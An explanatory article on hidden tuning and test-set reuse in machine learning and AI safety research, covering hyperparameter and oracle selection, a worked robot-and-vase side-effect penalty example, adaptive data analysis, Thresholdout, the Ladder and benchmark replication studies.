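# Hidden tuning to the test environment in machine learning and AI safety research

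## How tuning can put the answer into a method

Hidden tuning is the practice, usually innocent, of adjusting a method to the particular test on which its designers report a result, when readers cannot tell how much the adjustment contributed. The designers may have changed a numerical setting, the relative weights of several goals, or the rules of the test itself. Part of the method's success then comes from the designers' knowledge of what the right answer looked like, and the method may fail where nobody has tuned it. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have worried about this for decades. The concern also applies to AI safety research, because much of its evidence comes from small constructed tests in which a safety method keeps a system out of trouble or a system does something alarming. These tests matter almost entirely for what they imply about other situations.

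### Training, choosing and testing

A machine learning system gets most of its behaviour from data. Training an image classifier, for example, means adjusting millions of internal numbers in small steps until the classifier correctly labels a collection of example pictures. A good score on those pictures proves little, because a large enough model can memorise them. Researchers therefore fit the model on a training set and measure it on a test set that played no part in the fitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. Researchers use it to estimate the error to expect on a random future example. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, treat the test score as a statistical sample of that error, much as a poll is a sample of an electorate.

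Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary training does not learn, so people or a search procedure must choose them. They include the size of each adjustment step (the learning rate), the size of the model and how heavily to penalise a given mistake. The usual way to choose them, called tuning, is to try several values and keep the one that scores best. Tuning on the test set would mean it was no longer an independent sample, so careful researchers hold out a further portion of data, the validation set, for choosing settings and keep the test set for the final measurement.

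In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries out actions in a game, a simulator or a physical room and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. An environment is the task, data or simulated world in which people train or test a method. The target environment is the one in which they measure the result they report. Reinforcement learning researchers have often tuned their methods and measured their reported results in the same simulator. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) point out in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that a designer with a simulator can generate unlimited data and try unlimited variants, and so may know almost everything about the environment by the time of the official test.

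### Three places where the answer can enter

The most obvious way tuning can put the answer into a method is through the choice of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model. On this view, a person who tries forty learning rates and keeps the best one has been training the system by hand, on whatever data produced the forty scores. Whiteson and colleagues give the extreme case, using Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must learn to rock its way out of a valley. The best solution is well known, so a designer could write it in as the agent's starting behaviour and beat every program that actually learns. Nobody would accept that comparison, but a learning rate or a set of starting estimates that happens to suit Mountain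 Car also builds in some knowledge of the task, while looking like an ordinary technical choice.

Tuning can also put the answer into a method, less obviously, through the weights given to different goals. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers commonly build an agent for a task such as managing a water reservoir, where power output, irrigation and flood risk all matter. They give each goal a weight, combine the weighted goals into one reward, train the agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the behaviour, they change the weights and train again until they are satisfied. Hayes and colleagues object that this is a "semi-blind manual process" and that it gives engineers a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a government. In the process they describe, the standard of good behaviour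 is in the designer's head and reaches the agent only through the rejected attempts. The designer cannot easily work out the weights beforehand, because behaviour does not change in proportion to them. Doubling the weight on power output, for example, may not double the power produced.

The third place where tuning can occur is the evaluation protocol, and tuning it leaves the method unchanged. *Clever Methods of Overfitting* (Langford, 2005) lists ways in which researchers overstate performance, several of which involve only measurement. A researcher can report only the data sets on which the method does well, or compute several measures of success and report the most flattering. A researcher can also change the problem. In Langford's example, someone shuffles a time series before splitting it, so the model trains on days later than the ones it has to predict. Methodologists call this latitude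 "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the defensible choices in design, analysis and reporting that people can vary until they get the result they want.

Researchers also choose when to stop training. A model's score fluctuates during training, and programs usually save a copy of the model, or checkpoint, every so often. Anyone who picks the checkpoint with the best test score has tuned the stopping time to the test. With 20 settings and 50 checkpoints for each, that means checking 1,000 test scores, though the researchers may report trying only 20 settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz prevented this in the experiments where they let themselves consult the test data. They trained every model for the same fixed number of steps, considered only the final checkpoint and allowed 20 queries per algorithm.

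### The robot and the vase: an invented example

The following case is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A robot has to cross a hallway to reach a goal. Its designer wants it to do so without wrecking things, and does not want to list every object that the robot must leave alone. So the designer gives it a general rule. The robot earns 1 for reaching the goal, pays for any extra distance, and pays a penalty of λ (lambda) times its total effect on the room:

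score = reward − cost of the route − λ × effect

This is a task reward minus a weighted penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) and *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) propose the same general form but define "effect" far more carefully.

The short path across the hallway breaks a vase and has effect 1.5, so it scores 1 − 1.5λ. A detour avoids the vase but loses 0.2 for the extra distance and has effect 0.5, so it scores 0.8 − 0.5λ. Doing nothing scores 0. The robot chooses the option with the highest score, so it takes the detour, as its designer hoped, only when λ is between 0.2 and 1.6. It takes the short path and breaks the vase when λ is below 0.2, and does nothing when λ is above 1.6.

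Suppose the designer now tries λ at 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, sees the robot behave well at 0.3 and 1, and reports that the method avoids side effects with λ = 1. The report is true, but the method was supposed to work out for itself that the vase matters more than a slightly longer walk, and that getting the job done matters more than the small disturbance of the detour. Setting λ above 0.2 builds in the first judgment, and setting it below 1.6 builds in the second. The designer already knew both, and rejected 0.1 and 3 because the robot's behavior didn't match them.

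In the hallway, though, the sweep probably contributed little. The highest workable value is eight times the lowest, so a rough guess would probably have fallen within the range.

Suppose the robot is now in a storeroom, where it has to move a stack of boxes to reach the goal. The task itself has effect 5, or 6 if the robot also breaks a vase on the way. The rewards and distances are the same as before. The detour still beats the short path only when λ is above 0.2, but it beats doing nothing only when 0.8 − 5λ is above 0, which requires λ to be below 0.16. No value of λ meets both conditions, so the detour is never the best option.

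| Room | λ | Short path (vase broken) | Detour (vase intact) | Doing nothing | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| Hallway | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | takes the detour |
| Hallway | 2 | −2 | −0.2 | 0 | does nothing |
| Storeroom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| Storeroom | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.1 | 0 | does nothing |
| Storeroom | 1 | −5 | −4.2 | 0 | does nothing |

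In the storeroom, the robot switches from breaking the vase to standing still at a λ of about 0.167, with no good behaviour in between, so neither a finer sweep nor more trials in the hallway would help.

The designer could change the rule to count only effects beyond those the task requires. The detour then counts for 0 and the vase for 1 in both rooms, so any λ above 0.2 works. But someone has to decide which disturbances the task requires, so the judgement that went into choosing λ now goes into defining effect. A robot following the new rule would also carry out any task, however destructive, if the destruction was unavoidable.

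Penalties can also lead agents to do nothing in practice. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap" in which agents trained with a penalty and no reward for the outcome ended with zero success on every random restart. A designer who adjusts a penalty is often trying to avoid both a harmful agent and a useless one, and can use the test result to decide whether to raise or lower the penalty.

### Three kinds of hidden tuning

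People tend to call all of this overfitting, but the word covers at least three different faults, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Test-set overfitting occurs when someone fits choices to the chance features of one test sample, which makes the score too high. If a thousand programs guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, each should get about 50 right, but the luckiest will probably get around 65. Someone who reports only that program will appear to have a good method, but it should get only about 50 right on new questions. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes a less crude case, machine learning competitions in which teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data, alter the model and submit again. This is adaptive analysis, in which each step depends on results already seen from the same data. Once a team has changed its model in response to a score,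 the model is no longer independent of the hidden data, and the public score can keep rising after true performance has stopped improving. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* concludes that overfitting when choosing settings often has effects as large as the differences between learning algorithms that such comparisons are meant to measure.

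More data cures this fault. With 10,000 questions instead of 100, the luckiest of the thousand guessers gets less than 52 per cent.

Environment overfitting is success that depends on features of one environment and disappears in similar ones, even with unlimited data. The hallway is an example, because λ = 1 works there every time and fresh trials would only make the designer more confident. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish this from data overfitting, which fresh trials would expose. They add that adapting a method to the places where people will actually use it is not a fault. Choosing λ = 1 for the hallway is therefore a fault only if the designer claims that the robot will work in rooms in general.

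There is some evidence of how much this matters in reinforcement learning. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares tuning four algorithms separately for each of six environments, the conventional practice, with choosing one setting per algorithm for all six. Performance dropped substantially under the single setting. The paper treats a larger drop as a sign of more overfitting. That seems right if the user will have to run the algorithm without retuning it, but if the user can easily retune it for each new environment, the drop shows only that the algorithm needs tuning.

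Oracle selection means choosing settings using labels or scores from the target environment that a real user would not have. The clearest example comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from logged data because trying things out would be too expensive or dangerous. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) observed that researchers were choosing hyperparameters by running each candidate agent in the environment. Anyone who can do that has much less need for an offline method. They also found that the algorithms were not robust to hyperparameter choices, so this selection could affect the results.

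Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem in domain generalisation, which tries to build models that work on kinds of data absent from training, such as scans from a new hospital. Some earlier papers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results from oracle selection, which does use the test data, alongside results from two other selection methods. They label the oracle results clearly and say that they do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark.

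Using an oracle with access to the deployment results can substantially change which settings are selected. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), on a task called Hydrophobic Core, the oracle selected a learning rate about twice as large and a network four times as wide as those selected using validation data. An oracle can still be properly used to establish an upper bound. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), which studies rules for choosing among several views of an image when a model classifies it, uses an oracle to find the best accuracy that any such rule could reach, and states that the oracle "is not a method".

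The same paper shows how a precaution against one fault can leave another in place. Its proposed rule has two adjustable parameters. The researchers divided the images into five parts and chose the parameters for each part using only the other four, so that no image's own label influenced the settings used to score it. This protects against test-set overfitting. But they still tuned the new rule with labels from the same collection of images, which a user with unlabelled pictures could not do, and they left the rival method at its published setting. Their conclusion that the comparison is biased against their own rule is therefore doubtful.

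In the hallway, environment overfitting and oracle selection occur together, because the designer chose λ by checking whether the vase survived in the same room used for the reported result. Oracle selection can also occur without overfitting. If the designer swept λ again in every new room, the robot would behave well wherever a workable value existed, and there would be no overfitting to the hallway. But each sweep would still need someone who already knew that the vase mattered.

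This can happen even when researchers act in good faith. Whiteson and colleagues write that the bias is typically "implicit and unintentional", and that even well-intentioned researchers may build what they know about an environment into their design decisions. They cannot unlearn, for example, that the car in Mountain Car needs a run-up. Langford lists ways to overfit and admits to having used two of them himself and perhaps to having taken part in a third, which he calls overfitting by review. In his example, ten people submit papers to a conference and the organisers accept the one with the best result. Even if all ten tested honestly, once, on untouched data, the published number will still tend to be too high.

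Researchers broadly accept that hidden tuning happens, but they disagree about when it invalidates a result. Some think a score stops being reliable once people have repeatedly used the test data to make choices. Defenders of benchmarks answer that the scores may rise while the ranking of the methods stays correct. Others, including Whiteson and colleagues, hold that a method must work in environments its designer has not seen, even if the test data are fresh. Still others regard tuning as a legitimate part of building anything, as long as researchers count and report it.

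## The view that reusing test data makes results unreliable

The simplest evidence for this view comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) tested how easily they could support a false claim using accepted methods. They chose a claim that could not be true, that hearing a song changes a person's age. They played 20 undergraduates either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then asked for their birth dates. After they adjusted for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there is no real effect, and psychologists conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

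That account was accurate in every number but incomplete. The researchers had tested 34 students on three songs and dropped the third song. They had asked the students a dozen questions, most of which they didn't mention. They had also run the analysis after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues generated 15,000 sets of random numbers with no real effect in them and counted how often a researcher using each kind of freedom would still find one. The basic design had two groups of 20.

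| What the researcher may decide after seeing the data | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 more people per group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first three of these choices together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

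None of the four choices does much more than double the false positive rate on its own, and a reviewer would probably accept any of them. A researcher who makes all four is more likely than not to find an effect in pure noise. Checking the data more often also raises the false positive rate. Someone who starts with 10 people per group and tests again each time they add one person to each group, up to 50 per group, gets a false positive 22 per cent of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results. Two of the four choices, selecting among measures and dropping conditions, have close equivalents on Langford's list of ways to overfit in machine learning.

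The standard correction for running several tests is to require a lower p-value. Simmons and colleagues rejected it because nobody can say how many tests a researcher has in effect run. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that this effective number can be large even when the researcher ran only one test.

"The Garden of Forking Paths" describes an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths test when the questions are about health care or about the military. The researcher sees the expected pattern among men but not women, recalls a theory that men are more ideological, and tests for the effect in men. If the pattern had appeared among women instead, the researcher could have explained that too, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs only one test and doesn't search through many for a significant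 result. But different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test, and the p-value is calculated as if the choice of test didn't depend on the data.

Gelman and Loken defend criticising published papers for analyses that nobody performed, though they admit this may seem unfair. They argue that a p-value is already a statement about data that nobody collected, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what the researchers would have done with such data. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, concludes that even a full count of the analyses performed is not enough. Similarly, in machine learning, a list of the settings tried would not reveal the problem when a researcher looks at one set of results, changes the design and never runs the alternatives.

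They also limit their claim, writing that multiple comparisons "would not be a huge problem" with large samples, large real differences and accurate measurement. A psychologist may have 20 people per group, while a machine learning test set may contain 10,000 cases. So it matters a good deal how the damage depends on the number of cases and how often researchers consult them.

### How the error grows with the number of questions

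*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the mathematical study of this problem. In its model, the data are n cases, such as 10,000 labelled photographs, drawn at random from a population. An analyst asks k questions about averages, such as what share of photographs a given classifier labels correctly, and sees each answer before choosing the next question. The error is the largest gap between any of the k answers and the true value in the population.

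If the analyst writes down all the questions before seeing the data, the plain sample averages are accurate answers. With n cases, the probability that one average is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k questions, the probability that any average is wrong by more than ε is at most k times as large. For 10,000 cases and 1,000 questions, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every answer is within 2.3 percentage points of the truth. Asking more questions adds little error because the exponential shrinks quickly as ε increases, so the error grows only as √(log k / n).

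That argument covers a list of k questions fixed in advance. An adaptive analyst may also ask only k questions, but chooses each one based on the earlier answers. If each answer were a yes or no, there would be up to 2^k sequences of answers, each leading to its own next question. These are Gelman and Loken's forking paths, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so √(log k / n) becomes √(k / n).

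Adding random noise to each answer brings the error down again, to about k^(1/4) / √n. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, sets out all three rates. For 10,000 cases they give the following errors, in percentage points and leaving out constant factors:

| Questions | Fixed in advance: √(log k / n) | Adaptive, exact answers: √(k / n) | Adaptive, noisy answers: k^(1/4) / √n |
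|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 100 | 10 |

These figures depend on the constants in the formulas, so they are better for comparing rates of growth than for predicting the error in a particular study. The same formulas imply that keeping 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth takes about 2,800 cases if the questions are fixed, 400,000 if the questions adapt to earlier answers and the answers are exact, and 13,000 if the questions adapt and noise is added to the answers. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proved the rate behind the last figure, improving on an earlier one that would have required about 57,000 cases.

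An ordinary hyperparameter sweep is therefore less harmful than it may look. Someone who picks 1,000 learning rates beforehand, scores them all on the test set and reports the best is still in the first column. Reusing the test set becomes more harmful when the scores influence what the person builds next.

The analyst could instead divide the 10,000 cases into 1,000 batches and use a new batch for each question. This would remove the adaptivity entirely, but each answer would then be based on only 10 cases.

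### How useless predictors add up to a good score

An analyst could start with 10,000 cases whose labels are coin flips and 1,000 predictors that also guess by coin flip. Each predictor would get about half the cases right, but by luck about 500 would score slightly above half, averaging 50.4 per cent. The analyst could then keep those 500 and build a new classifier that takes their majority vote.

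On any one of the 10,000 cases, about 252 of the 500 votes will be correct on average, where pure chance would give 250. This surplus of 2 is small compared with the random variation in the count, which is about 11 votes, but it is enough to make the majority right on about 57 per cent of the cases. The votes all slightly favour the labels in this particular sample, so their small advantages add up while their errors partly cancel. They have no such advantage on new cases, where the classifier is right half the time.

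The analyst has asked 1,001 questions, and only the last depended on earlier answers. With 10,000 useless predictors instead of 1,000, the reported accuracy would be about 71 per cent. Smith gives somewhat lower figures for the same method: 55 per cent when there are a tenth as many questions as cases, and 67 per cent when there are as many questions as cases. In both calculations, the excess for 1,000 questions is well below the 32 points in the table, but it grows with √(k / n), in line with the formula.

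Someone could easily do this by accident. A standard way to build a classifier is to keep the features that seem to help and combine them, and the analyst here never looks at an individual label.

Smith also describes how an analyst can get a misleading answer much faster, with only two questions. The analyst words the first so that the last decimal places of the exact answer encode the whole data set. The second question is what share of cases belong to that data set. The answer is 100 per cent in the sample and nearly zero in a large population. Smith concedes that this looks contrived, but it shows that the more an analyst learns about a sample, the easier it becomes to find a question on which the sample is misleading.

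Noise works by limiting what the analyst learns. In the coin-flip example, the suggested noise is typically about 5.6 points, while the predictors' scores vary by only about half a point. The analyst would therefore be choosing among them nearly at random, and the majority vote would get only about 50.6 per cent of the sample right. However, the noise also puts every answer, including the last, off by around 5.6 points, which is hardly better than the 7 points of overfitting it prevents in this example. But the guarantee covers every possible way of choosing the questions, and the benefit grows with the number of questions.

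The proof uses differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. Nothing an analyst does with a private answer can make it less private, and the loss of privacy over k answers grows only with about √k. So even a long series of answers, together with the questions the analyst chooses in response, depends very little on any single record. If the answers are also close to the sample averages, they must be close to the population averages.

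### The reusable holdout

Most researchers would not accept 6 points of noise on every measurement. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reduce the cost by answering an easier question. A researcher who already has a score from the training set mainly needs to know whether that score holds up on the holdout set, the data kept out of training. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

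1. The analyst explores the training set without restriction and submits something to check, such as the accuracy of a classifier.
2. Thresholdout computes the value on both sets and compares the gap between them with a threshold T, to which it has added some random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller than the noisy threshold, it returns the training-set value. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
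4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout value with noise added, deducts one from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Successful checks reveal almost nothing about the holdout set, so they barely reduce its reliability for later checks. The number of checks can be exponential in n, provided that at most on the order of n² of them fail.

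Dwork and colleagues tested this on data in which the attributes were unrelated to the labels. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin-flip label. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label on the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign on the holdout set and was large enough on both, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This is common practice, and checking each attribute against held-out data makes it look careful. Averaged over 100 runs, the classifier scored over 63 per cent on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

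The agreement between the two sets is worrying because a researcher would normally take it as proof that the classifier had not overfitted. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same cases to choose the attributes and test the classifier.

When the same analyst could reach the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared, and the reported accuracy was valid to within the 4-point threshold. In a second experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a weak real connection with the label, enough for an ideal classifier to be right about 61 per cent of the time. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier, so the protection did not block all discoveries.

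The theorem doesn't quite cover the experiment's settings, however. The researchers set T to 0.04 and the tolerance, which controls the amount of noise, to 0.01, and they acknowledge that the proof needs higher values. Under the simpler of their two budget formulas, n times the square of the tolerance, these values give a budget of one failed check. Anyone who copied the settings would be relying on the experiment, with no useful guarantee from the theorem.

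Hardt, one of the inventors of the reusable holdout, presents it as an alternative to preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis before collecting the data. He considers preregistration too restrictive for most modern data analysis. The reusable holdout lets researchers change their analysis as they go, but someone must guard the data, because a researcher who has a copy of the test labels can bypass the algorithm.

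### The Ladder

Machine learning competitions guard against tuning to the test data. On Kaggle, the best-known competition platform, teams submit predictions for cases whose labels the organisers keep secret. After each submission, a public leaderboard shows the team's score on some of those cases, and the final ranking uses the others.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, observe that a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, computes the error rate of each new submission and compares it with the team's previous best. If the new rate is lower by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, and the team learns only that it has not clearly improved.

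The proof works by counting the possible paths. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can improve its score at most about 100 times, however many submissions it makes. A short list of when the improvements came and how large they were then describes the team's whole history, so the proof has to account for far fewer than 2^k paths. A smaller margin makes scores more precise but allows more paths. The best compromise gives an error of about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

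For 10,000 cases and 1,000 submissions that is 12 points, again ignoring constants, which is worse than the 6 points for noisy answers. But at a million submissions the Ladder's figure rises only to 13 points, while the figure for noisy answers reaches 32. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a randomised version whose error shrinks as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3), and showed that any further improvement would also mean progress on the general problem, on which researchers had been stuck for years.

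Choosing the margin would itself be a kind of tuning, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it from the data. This version publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In the first of two tests, they attacked a simulated leaderboard of 4,000 labels with random submissions, combining the higher-scoring ones by majority vote. The score became strongly biased under Kaggle's rules, which released results to five decimal places. Under the Ladder, it stayed within the range expected by chance, even after they adapted the attack to it.

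The second test used 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, with a few statistically insignificant swaps in the top ten, so it had not spoiled a working leaderboard. The result also counts somewhat against the view that reuse makes results unreliable, because the ordinary leaderboard had hardly overfitted.

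The Ladder can also fail if a team opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

 *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) nevertheless concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable for a reliable contest.

### What no method can do

The Ladder and Thresholdout both work by leaving some questions unanswered. A practical method that must answer every question can stay accurate for only a limited number of them. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can stay accurate on much more than n³ adaptive questions, where n is the number of test cases. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False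 Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of n², or around 100 million questions for 10,000 cases. The noisy methods already achieve this.

Both proofs construct an analyst who uses the answers to work out which cases are in the hidden sample. In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst recovers one case at a time, asking about n² questions to find each one, and leaves the recovered cases out of later questions. Eventually the algorithm can use only the few cases that the analyst hasn't recovered, and the analyst can easily find a question that it answers badly. The questions come from fingerprinting codes, which publishers use to trace pirated copies back to the customers who leaked them. Encryption prevents the algorithm from learning anything useful from the questions.

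The results depend on two conditions. The first is that some mathematical functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most modern cryptography also assumes. The second is that each case has enough attributes, as images and genomes do, for the possible combinations to far outnumber the cases. With only 20 yes-or-no attributes and many millions of cases, the sample would closely resemble the population on every question, and nobody could overfit to it.

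### Whether real researchers behave like the worst case

One objection to the hardness proofs is that they assume an analyst who already knows the population and tries to make the algorithm fail, whereas real researchers need a test set because they don't know the population. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) calls the lack of a more realistic model a central issue in the field. It proposes analysts whose knowledge evolves according to fixed rules as answers arrive, with limits on how strongly earlier answers can affect later questions. Depending on those limits, the error bounds range from the mild ones for questions fixed in advance to the severe ones for unrestricted analysts. In some settings the model covers gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains most machine learning systems. This may help explain why gradient descent overfits less than its constant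 reuse of the same data would suggest.

The usual reply, given in *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023), is that a method that stays accurate against a hostile analyst will stay accurate against any analyst. Theorists still assume an adversary, as in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026). This reasoning justifies planning for the worst when organising a competition, particularly as *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) warns that contestants can exploit the scores they receive. But it is a poor reason to dismiss a particular published result, because a study may still be right even if a guarantee of accuracy doesn't apply to it.

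Serious overfitting doesn't require a hostile analyst. Ullman, in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis*, stresses that it can happen to people who apply the classical tests correctly and correct for multiple comparisons. The simulated analyst who reached 63 per cent on random data selected variables in a common way. Simmons and colleagues needed only four ordinary choices to reach a false-positive rate of 61 per cent.

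Those examples, though, all involve either very few cases or a procedure that collects hundreds of tiny advantages from the same held-out data. A safety test with 50 scenarios has so few cases that chance alone gives a success rate near one half a standard error of 7 points, which a few rounds of redesign could easily exploit. The theory is much less informative about a test set of 10,000 cases and a research community that mostly checks whether a new model clearly beats the old one. Blum and Hardt remark that people who use a test set only in that way are in effect running the Ladder themselves, which could explain why the photo-quality contest showed so little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examines more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and so tests whether that contest was typical.

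## The view that reused benchmarks still rank methods correctly

The photo-quality contest was typical. Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They compared scores on the leaderboard's public cases with those on the private cases kept for the final ranking. The split between the two is usually random, so a team that had overfitted to the public cases should do worse on the private ones.

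In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two percentage points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. One of the five exceptions did not have a random split. The other four had very little test data, such as a public set of 90 cases or recordings from only seven people. Public and private scores matched closely even in the competition with the most submissions (35,247).

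Teams near the top of a leaderboard have probably adapted most to the public cases, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at just the top tenth of submissions. These scored about one point higher on the public cases than on the private ones in one large contest, and about one point lower in another. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

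The study by Roelofs and colleagues provides more evidence about scores than about rankings. They chose not to analyse changes in rank because teams with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) overstates the findings by citing the study as evidence that public leaderboards predicted the private rank order remarkably well.

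### Rebuilding two famous test sets

A Kaggle contest usually lasts a few months, but researchers may use a popular benchmark for a decade. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, were both about ten years old when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing classifiers on new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reported that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on new CIFAR-10 pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the tests to ImageNet and more CIFAR-10 models. The researchers took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

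| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

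Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the drop: chance, overfitting from reuse, and some difference between the old and new images. With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one percentage point. If reuse were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they followed the longest period of tuning. Gains on the old images should also have stopped carrying over to the new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

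The remaining explanation was the images themselves. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues asked paid workers whether each photograph showed the object in its label, and used the answers to build three versions of the new test set. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below that on the original test set in the version meant to match the old images, 3.2 points below in a version with a stricter cut-off for worker agreement, and 2.1 points above in a version containing only the photographs that workers accepted most often. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same source, so a seemingly minor decision about which photographs to keep could move the average score by about 14 points.

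This evidence cannot rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later left much less room for that explanation by tracing most of the drop in accuracy to how the new photographs were chosen. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the acceptance rates were rough. ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the confusing photographs from their collection, but the new candidates had not been filtered this way. A high acceptance rate was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new photograph than for an old one. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the photographs to 40 workers each, the average acceptance rate was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, which were supposed to match.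 After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

### Why the order survives

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how every score could fall while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, s. The classifier's chance of being right depends on its skill minus the image's difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

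accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Harder images mean a higher μ, which lowers everyone's accuracy, but a classifier with a higher s is still ahead. For example, a change in μ that takes one classifier from 90 per cent to 81 takes another from 80 to 67. The weaker classifier loses more, as happened on the rebuilt test sets. So the smaller losses of the newer models do not necessarily mean that they coped better with the change. Recht and colleagues present the model only as an illustration.

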